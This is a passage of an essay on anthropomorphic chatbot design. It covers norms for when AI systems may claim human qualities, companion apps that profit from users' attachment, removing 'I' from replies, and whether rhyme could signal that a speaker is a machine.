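Some uses seem to depend on human-like design. Babel and colleagues sort systems by the human qualities they claim to have. A robot vacuum cleaner claims none. An assistant can sound human while reminding users that it is only a machine, which the researchers think should be the norm for most applications. A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" without such a reminder implies that it has intentions. The researchers would allow this only for a strong reason, such as healthier habits. They would accept a system that claims emotions or a lasting self only in rare life-or-death situations.

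They admit that research casts doubt on whether a robot that is open about its lack of agency can work well as a tutor or companion, which is a problem for their norm. If it can't, a strict ban on pretence would deprive people of something useful. But the companies that sell companions profit from users' attachment, so they aren't the best judges of when the pretence is necessary. Public Citizen says that Replika, a companion app, received messages almost daily from users who believed their chatbots were sentient.

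A blanket ban on imitating humans would also prohibit some harmless systems. The human-imitating systems covered in *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) include programs that answer surveys in people's place or simulate, before a product's release, how people would use it. A researcher who sets up such a simulation knows that the respondents aren't real. The risk is that someone later presents the answers as public opinion.

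Critics who want less human-like chatbots often start with the word "I". Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, put the idea to ChatGPT, which generated the standard defence that "I don't know" is shorter and clearer than "This language model cannot answer that." Cooperman's solution was to leave out the speaker and write "Try another approach" or "Not an answerable question here", which are no clumsier than the originals. Another option, which FlowingData quotes from Kashmir Hill's reporting for the *New York Times*, is to say that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to a certain kind of request. This is wordy, but the user learns which company made the decision.

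Removing "I" from a chatbot's replies wouldn't end anthropomorphism, since people name even their vacuum cleaners. Public Citizen lists other features that encourage it, including human-sounding voices, faces, personal anecdotes, and pauses and "um"s that suggest thought. Companies add many of these deliberately and could remove them, and a chatbot would be no less useful without the "um"s.

Rhyme is a more interesting signal than Mason's remark suggests. Hidden marks need software to read them, and a label can disappear when someone copies the text, but a listener can still hear a rhyme when someone reads it aloud over the phone. Yet verse has no natural connection with machines disclosing what they are. Steel (2025) recounts that programmers were generating it in the 1950s, and people now use it to suggest that language models have human-like abilities. Alan Turing's imagined test of whether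 a machine could pass as human began with a request for a sonnet, though Perlow points out in *AI didn' ruin chess; it won't ruin poetry* that the human-like response Turing imagined was to decline.

People could learn to associate rhyme with machines, as they learned to stop at red lights, though they might then mistake human poets' work for a machine's. The bigger problem is accuracy. Someone with an allergy who asks what is in a dish needs the exact ingredients, even if they don't rhyme. Any model could also turn the verse back into ordinary prose in a second. A spoken notice at the start of a call, or a distinctive synthetic voice, would identify the speaker as a machine without changing the wording.
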